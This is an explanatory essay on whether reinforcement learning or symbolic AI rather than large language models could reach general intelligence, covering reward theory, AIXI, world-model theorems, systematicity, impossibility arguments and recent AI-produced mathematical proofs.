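# Could AI other than large language models reach general intelligence? The evidence from reinforcement learning and symbolic systems

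## What counts as non-LLM AI, and what the question asks

The most capable AI systems in public use in late 2026 are large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks first trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of human writing. Reinforcement learning (RL) and symbolic AI are older approaches. RL produces agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring more reward, while symbolic AI works on explicit facts, rules or programs. Both have outperformed people at particular tasks, and several prominent researchers expect general intelligence, roughly the ability to learn and do most of what people can, to come from one of them rather than from ever larger LLMs. Whether they are right depends partly on the evidence and partly on how the terms are defined, because today's LLMs already use a good deal of RL, and many systems proposed as alternatives include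 an LLM.

### How an LLM is made

An LLM starts as a network of numerical parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, whose values are not yet useful. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training on human-made data, the network takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable. After training on much of the internet and many books, the network can continue almost any text, and continuing a physics derivation well requires some grasp of physics.

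Developers then train the network further. They show it examples of instructions and good responses, and they apply reinforcement learning, at first with people's ratings as the reward and increasingly with a program or proof checker that confirms whether an answer is right. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes these later stages as starting to match and even overtake pretraining in their use of computing power. But most of what the models know comes from pretraining, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a survey of rival approaches in the news outlet Transformer. Both can be true, because a developer can spend enormous amounts of computing power on training that mostly improves how the network uses knowledge it already has.

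Once a model goes into service, its parameters, or weights, normally stay fixed. The software around it, called the harness, can store notes, search files and feed the results back in as text, so an agent can keep track of a job that lasts days even though its weights don't change. Continual learning is when a model keeps learning during use without losing what it learned before, and Genewein and colleagues list it among the ingredients that developers are still trying to add.

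### Rewards, rules and world models

Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton dissertation, sets out the standard form of the RL problem. At each time step $t$ the environment is in some state. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward $r_t$. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

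$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An agent starts on square 2 of a corridor of five squares. Square 1 holds a reward of 3, square 5 holds a reward of 10, and reaching either one ends the episode. The state is the agent's square, and the actions are left and right. Going left earns a reward of 3 on the first step. Going right earns nothing for two steps and 10 on the third, which is worth $\gamma^2 \times 10$ at the start, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, that comes to 8.1 and the agent should go right. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, it comes to 2.5 and the agent should go left.

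The agent has to find this out by walking. In Q-learning, a classic algorithm, it keeps an estimate of the value of each action on each square. After every step it corrects that estimate towards the reward it just received plus $\gamma$ times the best estimate for the next square. Suppose all estimates start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, the agent happens to walk right on three trips in a row, and it applies each correction in full. After the first trip, the only estimate that has changed is the one for stepping right from square 4, which is now 10. On the second trip the estimate for stepping right from square 3 becomes 9, and on the third the estimate for square 2 becomes 8.1. The reward affects the estimates one square further back on each trip. Better algorithms are faster, but the example shows why sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a system needs to reach a given skill, comes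 up so often in arguments about RL.

A world model is an internal model that predicts what will happen after each possible action. With an accurate one for the corridor, the agent could calculate the 8.1 without taking a step. World models can be learned from an agent's own experience or from recordings. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, favours networks that predict a compressed, abstract description of what comes next instead of every pixel. Having a world model does not separate these systems from LLMs, because next-piece prediction can evidently produce one too. Transformer recounts a 2022 experiment on a small text predictor that had seen only lists of moves from the board game Othello, yet its internal activity represented the board. Next-piece prediction can also produce good answers without a sound world model. In a later experiment that Transformer recounts, models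 predicted New York driving directions almost perfectly, although their internal map of the city was full of impossible routes.

A symbolic system would handle the corridor without any learning. A programmer could write the rule "if the large reward is fewer than five steps away, walk towards it". Or a computer could do a program search, looking through short programs for one that fits a few examples of good behaviour. In the 1970s researchers questioned doctors about how they recognise bacterial infections and coded the answers as hundreds of if-then rules. People could see exactly which rules led to each conclusion, but the rules left out anything the doctors couldn't put into words.

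### Where the boundary runs

A workable test for "non-LLM" is whether any part of the system owes its ability to pretraining on a very large body of human language. Applied to five cases, from the clearest outsider to the clearest insider, it gives this:

| System | Language pretraining | Does it count as non-LLM? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent trained from scratch, with no human examples and no pretrained language model | None | Yes |
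| A hand-written rule system | None; people put the knowledge in directly | Yes |
| A small neural network trained only on puzzles | None | Yes, though it may use neither RL nor symbols |
| A neurosymbolic system (a neural network joined to explicit rules or programs) that contains an LLM | In one component | No; it is a hybrid |
| An LLM trained further by reinforcement | At the base of everything | No |

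A non-LLM system does not necessarily learn from scratch. The rule system is full of human knowledge, and a world model trained on household video depends on human-made data as an LLM does, though not on text. Such systems provide evidence about whether AI needs language pretraining, but they leave open whether it needs human knowledge or data.

Hybrid systems are the hardest category to judge in practice. When an LLM proposes solutions and a symbolic checker rejects the bad ones, supporters of either method can credit their preferred one for the result. The only way to settle the question is to remove one component and measure how well the other performs alone.

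The bottom row is also debatable. Ding presents pretrained models as a way for an RL agent to explore more sensibly than it could from a blank start, and on that view an LLM trained with rewards is an RL agent that pretraining has given a very good start. That description is reasonable, given how much computing power now goes into the reward stages. It doesn't change the boundary, though, because sceptics of LLMs dispute whether that pretraining is necessary.

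### Replacement, succession, combination

People who doubt that LLMs lead to general intelligence may mean different things, and evidence for one claim often doesn't support another.

Replacement is the claim that a system with no language pretraining can itself become general. David Silver, who led DeepMind's RL research from 2013 to 2026 before founding a company, holds a nearly pure version of this view. He is betting on models that learn from experience and play without imitating any human data. His strongest evidence is AlphaZero, the 2017 program that learned several board games this way and beat the specialised programs. AlphaZero is good evidence that the learning method can go beyond human examples, but board games have exact rules and a clear winner, and most of what people do has neither.

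Succession is the claim that LLMs will stall and another approach will take over. Most of the well-known quotations support only the first part. LeCun said before leaving Meta that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has described the field as back in an "age of research". Both were talking about the limits of scaling. Even if LLMs did stall, that would not show that RL or symbolic AI was ready to replace them, and Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. Adam Marblestone, who heads the research organisation Convergent Research, points out that a scaled-up LLM might itself invent the successor by working as a researcher, though he doubts that this will happen soon.

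Combination is the claim that reinforcement learning or symbolic methods supply something LLMs lack. Yuan Cao, co-founder of the start-up Unreasonable Labs, argues that a model with a fixed design and fixed weights can recombine what it has stored but cannot produce truly new concepts, so it needs a symbolic procedure alongside it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly even chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Combination is by far the easiest of these claims to defend, and part of it is already true, because reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers accounts for much of the recent progress in LLM reasoning and coding.

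Replacement can be true while succession is false, and vice versa. If an agent trained on games became general decades after LLMs did, replacement would be true and succession false. If LLMs gave way to a design that still began by training on internet text, the reverse would hold. Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that the current recipe is insufficient for human-level AI. However, they class the missing ingredients they name first, such as working memory and continual learning, as evolutions of the current approach, and large teams are now adding these to LLMs. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as pretraining by reinforcement and explicit world models, and say that such shifts are very hard to predict. The consensus therefore supports combination but gives little support to replacement.

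### Two definitions of general intelligence

Some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are based on breadth. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) count a system as AGI if it matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both its range of mental abilities and its skill at each. They take ten broad abilities from the psychology of human testing, including general knowledge, reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory storage, and give each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both models, since superseded, scored zero on long-term memory storage, which is about what one would expect of systems whose weights don't change in use. Genewein and colleagues use a rougher version of this definition, requiring median human level on most cognitive tasks.

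The other family of definitions judges a system by how efficiently it learns. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a series of puzzle tests (the latest is ARC-AGI-3), defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". The idea comes from the researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, after accounting for its built-in knowledge, its experience and how hard the generalisation is. He accounts for these because a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to almost any level of skill, and that skill then reveals little about how the system would handle something new.

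*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) favors adaptation. It argues that human cognition isn't general in any meaningful way, that no system with finite resources could do everything well, and that speed of adaptation can at least be measured. This is a strong objection to definitions that demand success at every task, but it is weaker against the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses a finite list of abilities and comes with tests.

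The choice between breadth and efficiency matters a great deal for the alternatives. If breadth is the standard, LLMs start far ahead. A system that had never met human language would lose the marks for general knowledge and for reading and writing, a fifth of the total, and probably much of the rest, since so many of the questions are in words. If efficiency is the standard, the vast amount of text LLMs have read counts against them, and the alternatives look more competitive. Efficiency is still a hard standard for RL. A writer for Transformer needed 50 supervised hours of driving to qualify for a Florida licence, while Waymo's driving model, which does learn from experience, has covered more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones. The comparison favours the human, who had already spent a childhood learning to see and move. Program search can work from a handful of examples,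 but only where its designers have already supplied the right building blocks, which Chollet's definition counts as prior knowledge.

A demanding standard for general intelligence would require a system to learn and do most tasks people can, about as efficiently as they do. No LLM or other AI system meets this standard yet.

### The level an alternative has to reach

Meanwhile, LLM agents have begun to do paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 real projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. About a year later,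 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model, 17.9% for its predecessor, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The best agent still fails most of the projects, and the index leaves out physical labour and anything that requires dealing with people, so 41.3% is not a share of all jobs. The figure still poses a difficulty for the replacement claim, because every project starts with a written brief that an agent with no grasp of human language could not read.

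LLMs also have weak spots on much easier tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 short prompts that most people can solve, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answer 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average drops to 85.8% when a family counts only if all sixteen tries, four per variant, are correct. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. More reasoning time helps little with these. Moving Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its consistency score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic families, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

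Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model got wrong in mid-2026, so the exam overrepresents models' weaknesses. Individual people scored 90.8% on the original prompt of each family, below the top models' single-try scores, and they were not tested sixteen times. Still, advocates of world models would predict a persistent weakness in vision in systems trained mainly on text, and that weakness is the most obvious opening for an alternative to LLMs. The opening may close soon, since GPT-6 Astra had a consistency score of 73.9% on the vision families and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, also an LLM, reached 90.2%.

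## What theory says reward and symbols can achieve

The case that AI other than large language models could reach general intelligence rests partly on arguments about systems nobody has built. Several of these arguments come with proofs, which tend to hold up better than the conclusions people draw from them.

### Can reward express every goal?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, proposed what researchers call the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising expected total reward, where the reward is always a single number. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, combine it with a definition by the AI pioneer John McCarthy to get a short argument:

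- Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.
- Any goal can be expressed as getting as much total reward as possible, on average.
- RL is the study of how to get as much reward as possible.
- So whoever solves RL has done enough to build AI.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, and Bowling and colleagues studied exactly when the claim about goals is true. They define a history as a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as a ranking of histories and of gambles over histories. Then they ask which rankings a reward can reproduce.

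Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. The ranking must cover every pair of options, and it must contain no cycles. Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, must not change which of them ranks higher (independence). And if A ranks above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B (continuity). A ranking that meets these four conditions can be turned into a utility number for each history, but the number may depend on the whole history, so an agent would need perfect memory to work out its reward. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition: putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories scales the difference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ that depends only on that step. They prove that a ranking meets all five conditions if and only if its utilities obey

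$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t\cdot h$ is the history $h$ with step $t$ placed before it. In the five-square corridor, with a discount of 0.9, walking right three times from square 2 is worth $0+0.9\times(0+0.9\times10)=8.1$, the same figure as before.

Some ordinary-sounding goals can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a night guard passes two doors and turns left or right at each, and the guard's employer wants the two turns to differ, in either order. The reward can depend only on the current door and the current turn. Left-then-right has to beat left-then-left, so right must have a higher reward than left at the second door. Right-then-left also has to beat right-then-right, so left must have a higher reward than right at the second door. No reward can meet both conditions. David Abel and colleagues proved in *On the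 Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that tasks of this kind exist, and they gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever there is one. The guard's problem is easily fixed by counting the previous turn as part of the current state.

Hard limits are more difficult to express as a reward. Suppose a taxi firm wants the highest average profit that keeps its average safety score at zero or above. Plan A earns 2 with a safety score of 1, plan B earns 10 with a score of −1, and plan C earns 0 with a score of 3. The firm prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose the firm must choose between two coin tosses, one between A and C and the other between B and C. The first earns 1 on average with a safety score of 2, and the second earns 5 with a score of 1. Both respect the limit, so the firm prefers the toss that includes B. This reversal violates independence, so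 no reward can reproduce the firm's ranking. Bowling and colleagues construct an example of the same form, and another in which a limit violates continuity.

Saying that a rational firm wouldn't have such a goal, and would instead put a price on safety and add that to the profit, turns the reward hypothesis into a claim about which goals people ought to have. Either way, the objection matters little for whether RL can lead to general intelligence. A designer who can't write a perfect reward for a taxi can usually write a good approximation, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to train the taxi even when it applies.

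### "Reward is Enough"

In 2021 Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup went further in *Reward is Enough*, arguing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. One of their examples is a squirrel whose reward is to avoid hunger. To do well, it has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, plan for winter and outwit other squirrels. It needs no separate goals for perception, memory, planning and social skill, because avoiding hunger in its environment requires all of them.

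The argument depends on two assumptions: the world is rich enough that an agent can't earn much reward without these abilities, and the learning method is strong enough to acquire them. The squirrel supports the first assumption fairly well but the second much less, because a squirrel starts life with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while an agent that learns from scratch starts with random parameters. Silver and his co-authors offered no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and conjectured that powerful RL agents in complex environments would become intelligent in practice.

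Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that a single number can't represent everything an intelligent agent has to weigh, and that rewards with several components should be the general case. The taxi firm shows that they have a point. But an agent with separate signals for hunger, pain and company would still be an RL agent, so their objection is to the form of the reward and doesn't threaten RL as an approach. The missing guarantee about experience is the bigger problem.

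### A formula for intelligence and a perfect agent

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to write down what such an agent would be maximising. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates $\mu$. An environment with a 5-bit description has a weight of 1/32 and one with a 15-bit description has a weight of 1/32,768, so the same reward counts 1,024 times as much in the simpler one. The formula is a very pure version of the breadth standard for general intelligence, because it covers every environment in $E$.

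The measure grew out of Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfect learning agent. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it treats every computable one as a candidate and gives each a starting weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$. It drops the candidates that its observations rule out, reweights the rest, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across them. The sum above is an agent's reward averaged over all candidates with those starting weights, so AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

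Nobody can build it, because finding $K(\mu)$ means finding the shortest program that does a certain job, and ruling out a shorter program may require waiting for it to finish. Some programs never finish, and no general method can tell which. Hutter also described a computable version that considers only programs up to a length $l$ that run for at most a time $t$, but every decision takes on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ steps. Even with $l$ at 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$.

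A subtler problem is that AIXI's optimality is always relative to a choice of starting assumptions. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI behave terribly. In one such language, the shortest programs describe worlds where any departure from some fixed behaviour is punished forever, so AIXI never tests whether that is true. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a related objection to using Occam's razor (the preference for simple hypotheses) to motivate the measure.

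The formula is an awkward test for the same reasons. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that it can be computed only in the limit, and they estimate it by running agents in many randomly generated programs. An agent could do well there and still be useless in an office, because the formula gives environments that complicated almost no weight. AIXI does show that learning from reward does not in itself keep an agent from reaching the best possible performance. Given unlimited computation and enough experience, an agent that starts out knowing nothing about people could in principle match them at everything.

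### General agents need world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent with many long-range goals can't act intelligently without an internal model of the world. The theorem applies to agents that people might actually build. Some roboticists had argued for decades that an agent needs no such model, since it can always look at the world itself.

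They consider an environment with finitely many states, where taking a given action in one state leads to another state with some fixed probability $p$. The agent receives goals made of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. It needn't be perfect. Its chance of reaching each goal only has to be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best chance anyone could have. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then estimate every such $p$, with an error of at most

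$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

The observer does this by offering either-or goals. Suppose a robot sometimes slips on a ramp. The observer asks it to achieve either "climb the ramp successfully at most 30 times in 100 tries" or "climb it successfully more than 30 times in 100", and its first move commits it to one of them. A competent robot picks the likelier one. The observer repeats this with 31, 32 and so on, and estimates how often the robot slips from the number at which its choice switches. If the true probability is one half and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals with 100 steps and about 0.007 for goals with 10,000. For two-step goals the bound is about 0.75, which is useless. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action needn't contain any such model.

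They tested the idea on a small simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length, their trained agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. A simplified version of the method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem covers only worlds that the agent can observe completely, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partially observable ones. The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but not whether the agent uses that information to plan. Yann LeCun and others who want explicit world models can cite it as support for the claim that general agents need one. But the theorem applies whatever the agent's design or training,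 so an LLM agent that reliably reached many long-range goals would also contain a world model, even if nobody had built one in. Richens and colleagues also conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. Where the world is too unpredictable to model, no agent can be guaranteed to reach a wide range of goals.

### Symbols, variables and who bit whom

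The theoretical case for symbols starts from something people do without noticing. Anyone who can understand "the dog bit the man" can also understand "the man bit the dog". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this systematicity, and in 1988 they built an argument on it against the neural networks of their day:

- Human thought is systematic: the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think its rearrangements.
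- A system that builds thoughts from reusable parts in definite roles is bound to be systematic.
- A network that only associates patterns might be systematic or might not, depending on its training.
- So the mind is a symbol system, and a network can explain thought only by implementing one.

A simple network has trouble with binding, which means keeping track of which thing fills which role. Let dog be the vector $(1,0)$ and man be $(0,1)$. A network that represents a sentence by adding up its words gets $(1,1)$ from these words in both "dog bit man" and "man bit dog", so it can't tell the sentences apart. A symbolic system represents them as bit(dog, man) and bit(man, dog), and a rule such as "if bit($x$, $y$), then $y$ needs a doctor" works for any $x$ and $y$, including ones that are new to the system.

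Networks can do binding too, however. Paul Smolensky showed how in 1990. Give the roles vectors as well, biter $(1,0)$ and bitten $(0,1)$, multiply each word by its role, and add the results. With a row for each word and a column for each role, the two sentences become

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column holds the biter, which is the dog in one case and the man in the other. Fodor's side answered that a network like this simply implements symbols. They may be right, but they concede a lot, because the dispute is then about whether a network can learn to bind by itself.

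Gary Marcus argued around 2000 that the standard networks of the time could not extend a rule to inputs unlike those they were trained on. Suppose a network learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, so the last digit is always 0. Given 1111, it typically writes 1110, whereas a person who has seen 0110 copied as 0110 will write 1111. The network fails because training adjusts each connection in proportion to the activity of the input at its start. The last input was always 0, so its connections never changed, and the last output learned only to stay at 0. A system that uses the rule "the output equals $x$", where $x$ is a variable, copies 1111 correctly. Marcus and colleagues also reported in 1999 that seven-month-old babies, after about two minutes of listening to syllable patterns like "ga ti ga", could tell the same pattern from a different one in entirely new syllables.

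Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published the best-known reply in 2023. They trained a small network of the kind LLMs use on many invented miniature languages, changing the meanings of the words each time. In one language, "dax" might stand for a red circle and "fep" for doing something three times, and the network had to work out "dax fep" from a few examples. Through this training, it learned how to pick up new words and combine them. On fresh examples, it gave the rule-following answer about four times in five, roughly as often as human volunteers did, and made some of the same kinds of mistake. So a network with no built-in symbols can learn to be systematic if its training rewards this.

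On two standard tests of composition, Lake and Baroni's method got almost everything right when familiar words appeared in new combinations, but everything wrong when the correct answer was longer than any it had seen or the sentence had a new structure. A program that follows a grammar would handle both kinds of case. Their network was tiny by the standards of LLMs, and training on a much wider range of text and code may close much of the gap, but no theorem guarantees that it will close all of it. Systematicity is therefore a good reason to want variables and rules somewhere in a general system, but a much weaker reason to think people must write them in by hand.

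### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

One theoretical result would make the choice between these approaches almost irrelevant. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that nobody can feasibly build AI with human-like cognition. Their argument is:

- To build human-like AI from data is to take samples of what people do in various situations and find a program that behaves similarly.
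- Any efficient way of doing this would also give an efficient solution to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance.
- Perfect-vs-Chance has no efficient solution, as Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 (assuming, as nearly all computer scientists do, that a large class of hard problems has no efficient solutions).
- So no efficient method can build human-like AI from data.

In the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, a source produces strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to find out which. Suppose a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has a method that finds human-like programs. We could run it many times on the labelled strings, treating them as situations and behaviours, and test the best resulting program on fresh strings. If that program clearly beat a coin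 toss, a perfect program would have to exist, and otherwise none would. Ingenia's method would then solve the unsolvable problem, so the method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues favour Ingenia in their assumptions, allowing perfect data and any learning method, present or future, and requiring the program to beat chance by only a small margin.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to any source of labelled strings. Human behaviour is highly structured, and a method could exploit that structure while failing on strings from an arbitrary source. If the proof worked as it stands, replacing "human behaviour" with "photographs and their labels" would prove that computers can't learn to recognise images from ImageNet, a standard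 collection, which they have done since 2012. The same approach would even prove that they can't learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

A defender of the proof might say that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including ones that scramble their input beyond recovery, so human behaviour contains the hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that nobody has shown people do this in a way that matters, and that data which included the written steps might be much easier to learn from. A repaired proof would need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and account for the fact that some learning methods suit some kinds of data. Guerzhoy doesn't claim the opposite result, and he agrees that nobody has proved artificial general intelligence is inevitable. His rebuttal looks decisive against the proof as published. LLMs are another reason to doubt the proof. They continue human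 writing far better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that any such system must fail to beat chance as situations become more complex.

If the proof were repaired, it would apply to RL and program search when the goal is to match human behaviour, because it allows any method of finding the program. But an agent that learns from scratch usually has a different goal, which the theorem does not cover. It has to win the game or finish the job, whether or not a person would have done it the same way. An LLM trained with rewards for correct answers is in much the same position, so the proof gives little support for ruling out LLMs while keeping the alternatives.

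Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make a broader impossibility argument: human intelligence comes from complex systems that no computable model can capture, so machines will never cope with open-ended environments. This would rule out every approach in this debate. The argument's weak step is its assumption that a machine must model the system that produces intelligence in order to do what that system does. They also dismiss rising benchmark scores, partly because the test answers may have leaked into the training data. That criticism is often fair, but it doesn't apply to problems whose answers nobody knew.

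### Do systems that imitate people have a ceiling?

Sutton thinks LLMs have a more specific limitation. The title of one Chinese article about his new company, Oak Lab, describes it as a declaration of war on LLMs, and according to the article, by 钟 (2026), in *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*, he considers LLMs very good at imitating people but unable to evaluate their own output or truly discover anything. In a podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts LLMs at roughly a quarter of intelligence. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience. They reason that new theorems and new technologies lie outside existing human data, so no amount of that data can contain them. Put as an argument:

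- LLMs learn by imitating what people have written.
- An imitator can't surpass the people it imitates, and has no standard of its own for telling good results from bad.
- So results beyond human knowledge must come from agents that learn from experience.

Even in theory, learning by imitation doesn't necessarily limit a system to the abilities of the people it imitates, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. The writer of the textbook sentence "8,633 is the product of 89 and 97" only had to multiply two numbers. A network that has read "8,633 is the product of" must factor 8,633 to predict the rest, which is harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this point in 2023 with an example from cryptography, where predicting the text perfectly would mean breaking a code that its author could not break. Prediction can therefore require more than human ability, though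 training won't necessarily produce it.

The other premise, that LLMs learn by imitation, was roughly true of the models of 2022 but is now out of date, because developers have added reward stages to training. Learning from checked answers is learning from experience in Silver and Sutton's sense. They counted AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that practised on millions of formal proofs, as an example of learning from experience.

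Results in mathematics in 2026 tested the ceiling. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this the first somewhat famous problem settled by an LLM. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) reports that the AI's original proof was completely valid, though people later improved it a good deal. In the same paper, the mathematician Timothy Gowers says he spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be "all over for mathematicians".

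In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain systems of polynomial equations can be reversed. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reported that several independent mathematicians had confirmed the result. In August an unreleased Claude model made a major advance on how prime numbers are distributed, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* identified that model, too, as an LLM. Anthropic said the advance came unintentionally from an attempt to settle the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

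On November 20, Alpöge, working with Claude, released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams reports that independent mathematicians checked it with several programs. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) recounts that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Alpöge credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

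The coverage is less clear about what kind of system produced two other results. Scientific American says only that an internal model produced OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds, and it also passed a check in Lean. In October OpenAI released 706 results at once. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who counted 372 papers in the release, sees no direct practical use for any of them, but expects some to prove useful once people have understood the ideas. In *The Mathocalypse*, he is emphatic that this is how mathematics normally becomes useful (Aaronson, 2026).

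In the cases where the system's type is known, an LLM produced results beyond anything people had published. This refutes the claim that systems that start from human text can't produce new knowledge. It doesn't show that imitation alone could have produced these results, because the models were also trained with rewards and, in several cases, had a checker to test their work. Nor does it show that people couldn't have reached the same results. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement, and mathematicians were still working through it in late November.

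The proofs differ from human proofs in more than wording. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* with the traditional ones by which earlier results each proof cites. Separate AI runs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled Euclid, and the gap was wider for harder propositions. One would expect this of systems that have learned to look for what works, though the comparison can't show which stage of training produced the style.

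The complaint that LLMs can't judge their own work holds up better, at least outside mathematics. Lean checked all 17 million lines, but no comparable checker exists for a business plan or a history book. Even in mathematics, Lean checks little beyond correctness. Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate its August result. Human experts have also had to unpack what an AI proved about a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, a proof that Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) distinguishes from other recent AI proofs. If Silver and Sutton are right, LLMs should now hit the ceiling wherever nobody can supply a reliable reward. But an RL agent trained from scratch also needs a reward, so it would hit the same ceiling there.

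### Possible, at an unknown price

None of these theorems establishes how much experience an agent needs to reach general intelligence, and a toy problem shows why. Suppose a corridor has 30 doors, each with a left and a right handle. One handle opens the door, the other sends the agent back to the start, and the only reward lies behind the last door. An agent that chooses handles at random and remembers nothing succeeds about once in $2^{30}$ attempts, or roughly once in a billion. An agent that remembers which handles failed needs at most 31 attempts, since each failure reveals the correct handle for one more door. An agent that can read a note saying "always use the left handle" needs only one attempt. The reward hypothesis treats the task as identical for all three agents because the reward is the same.

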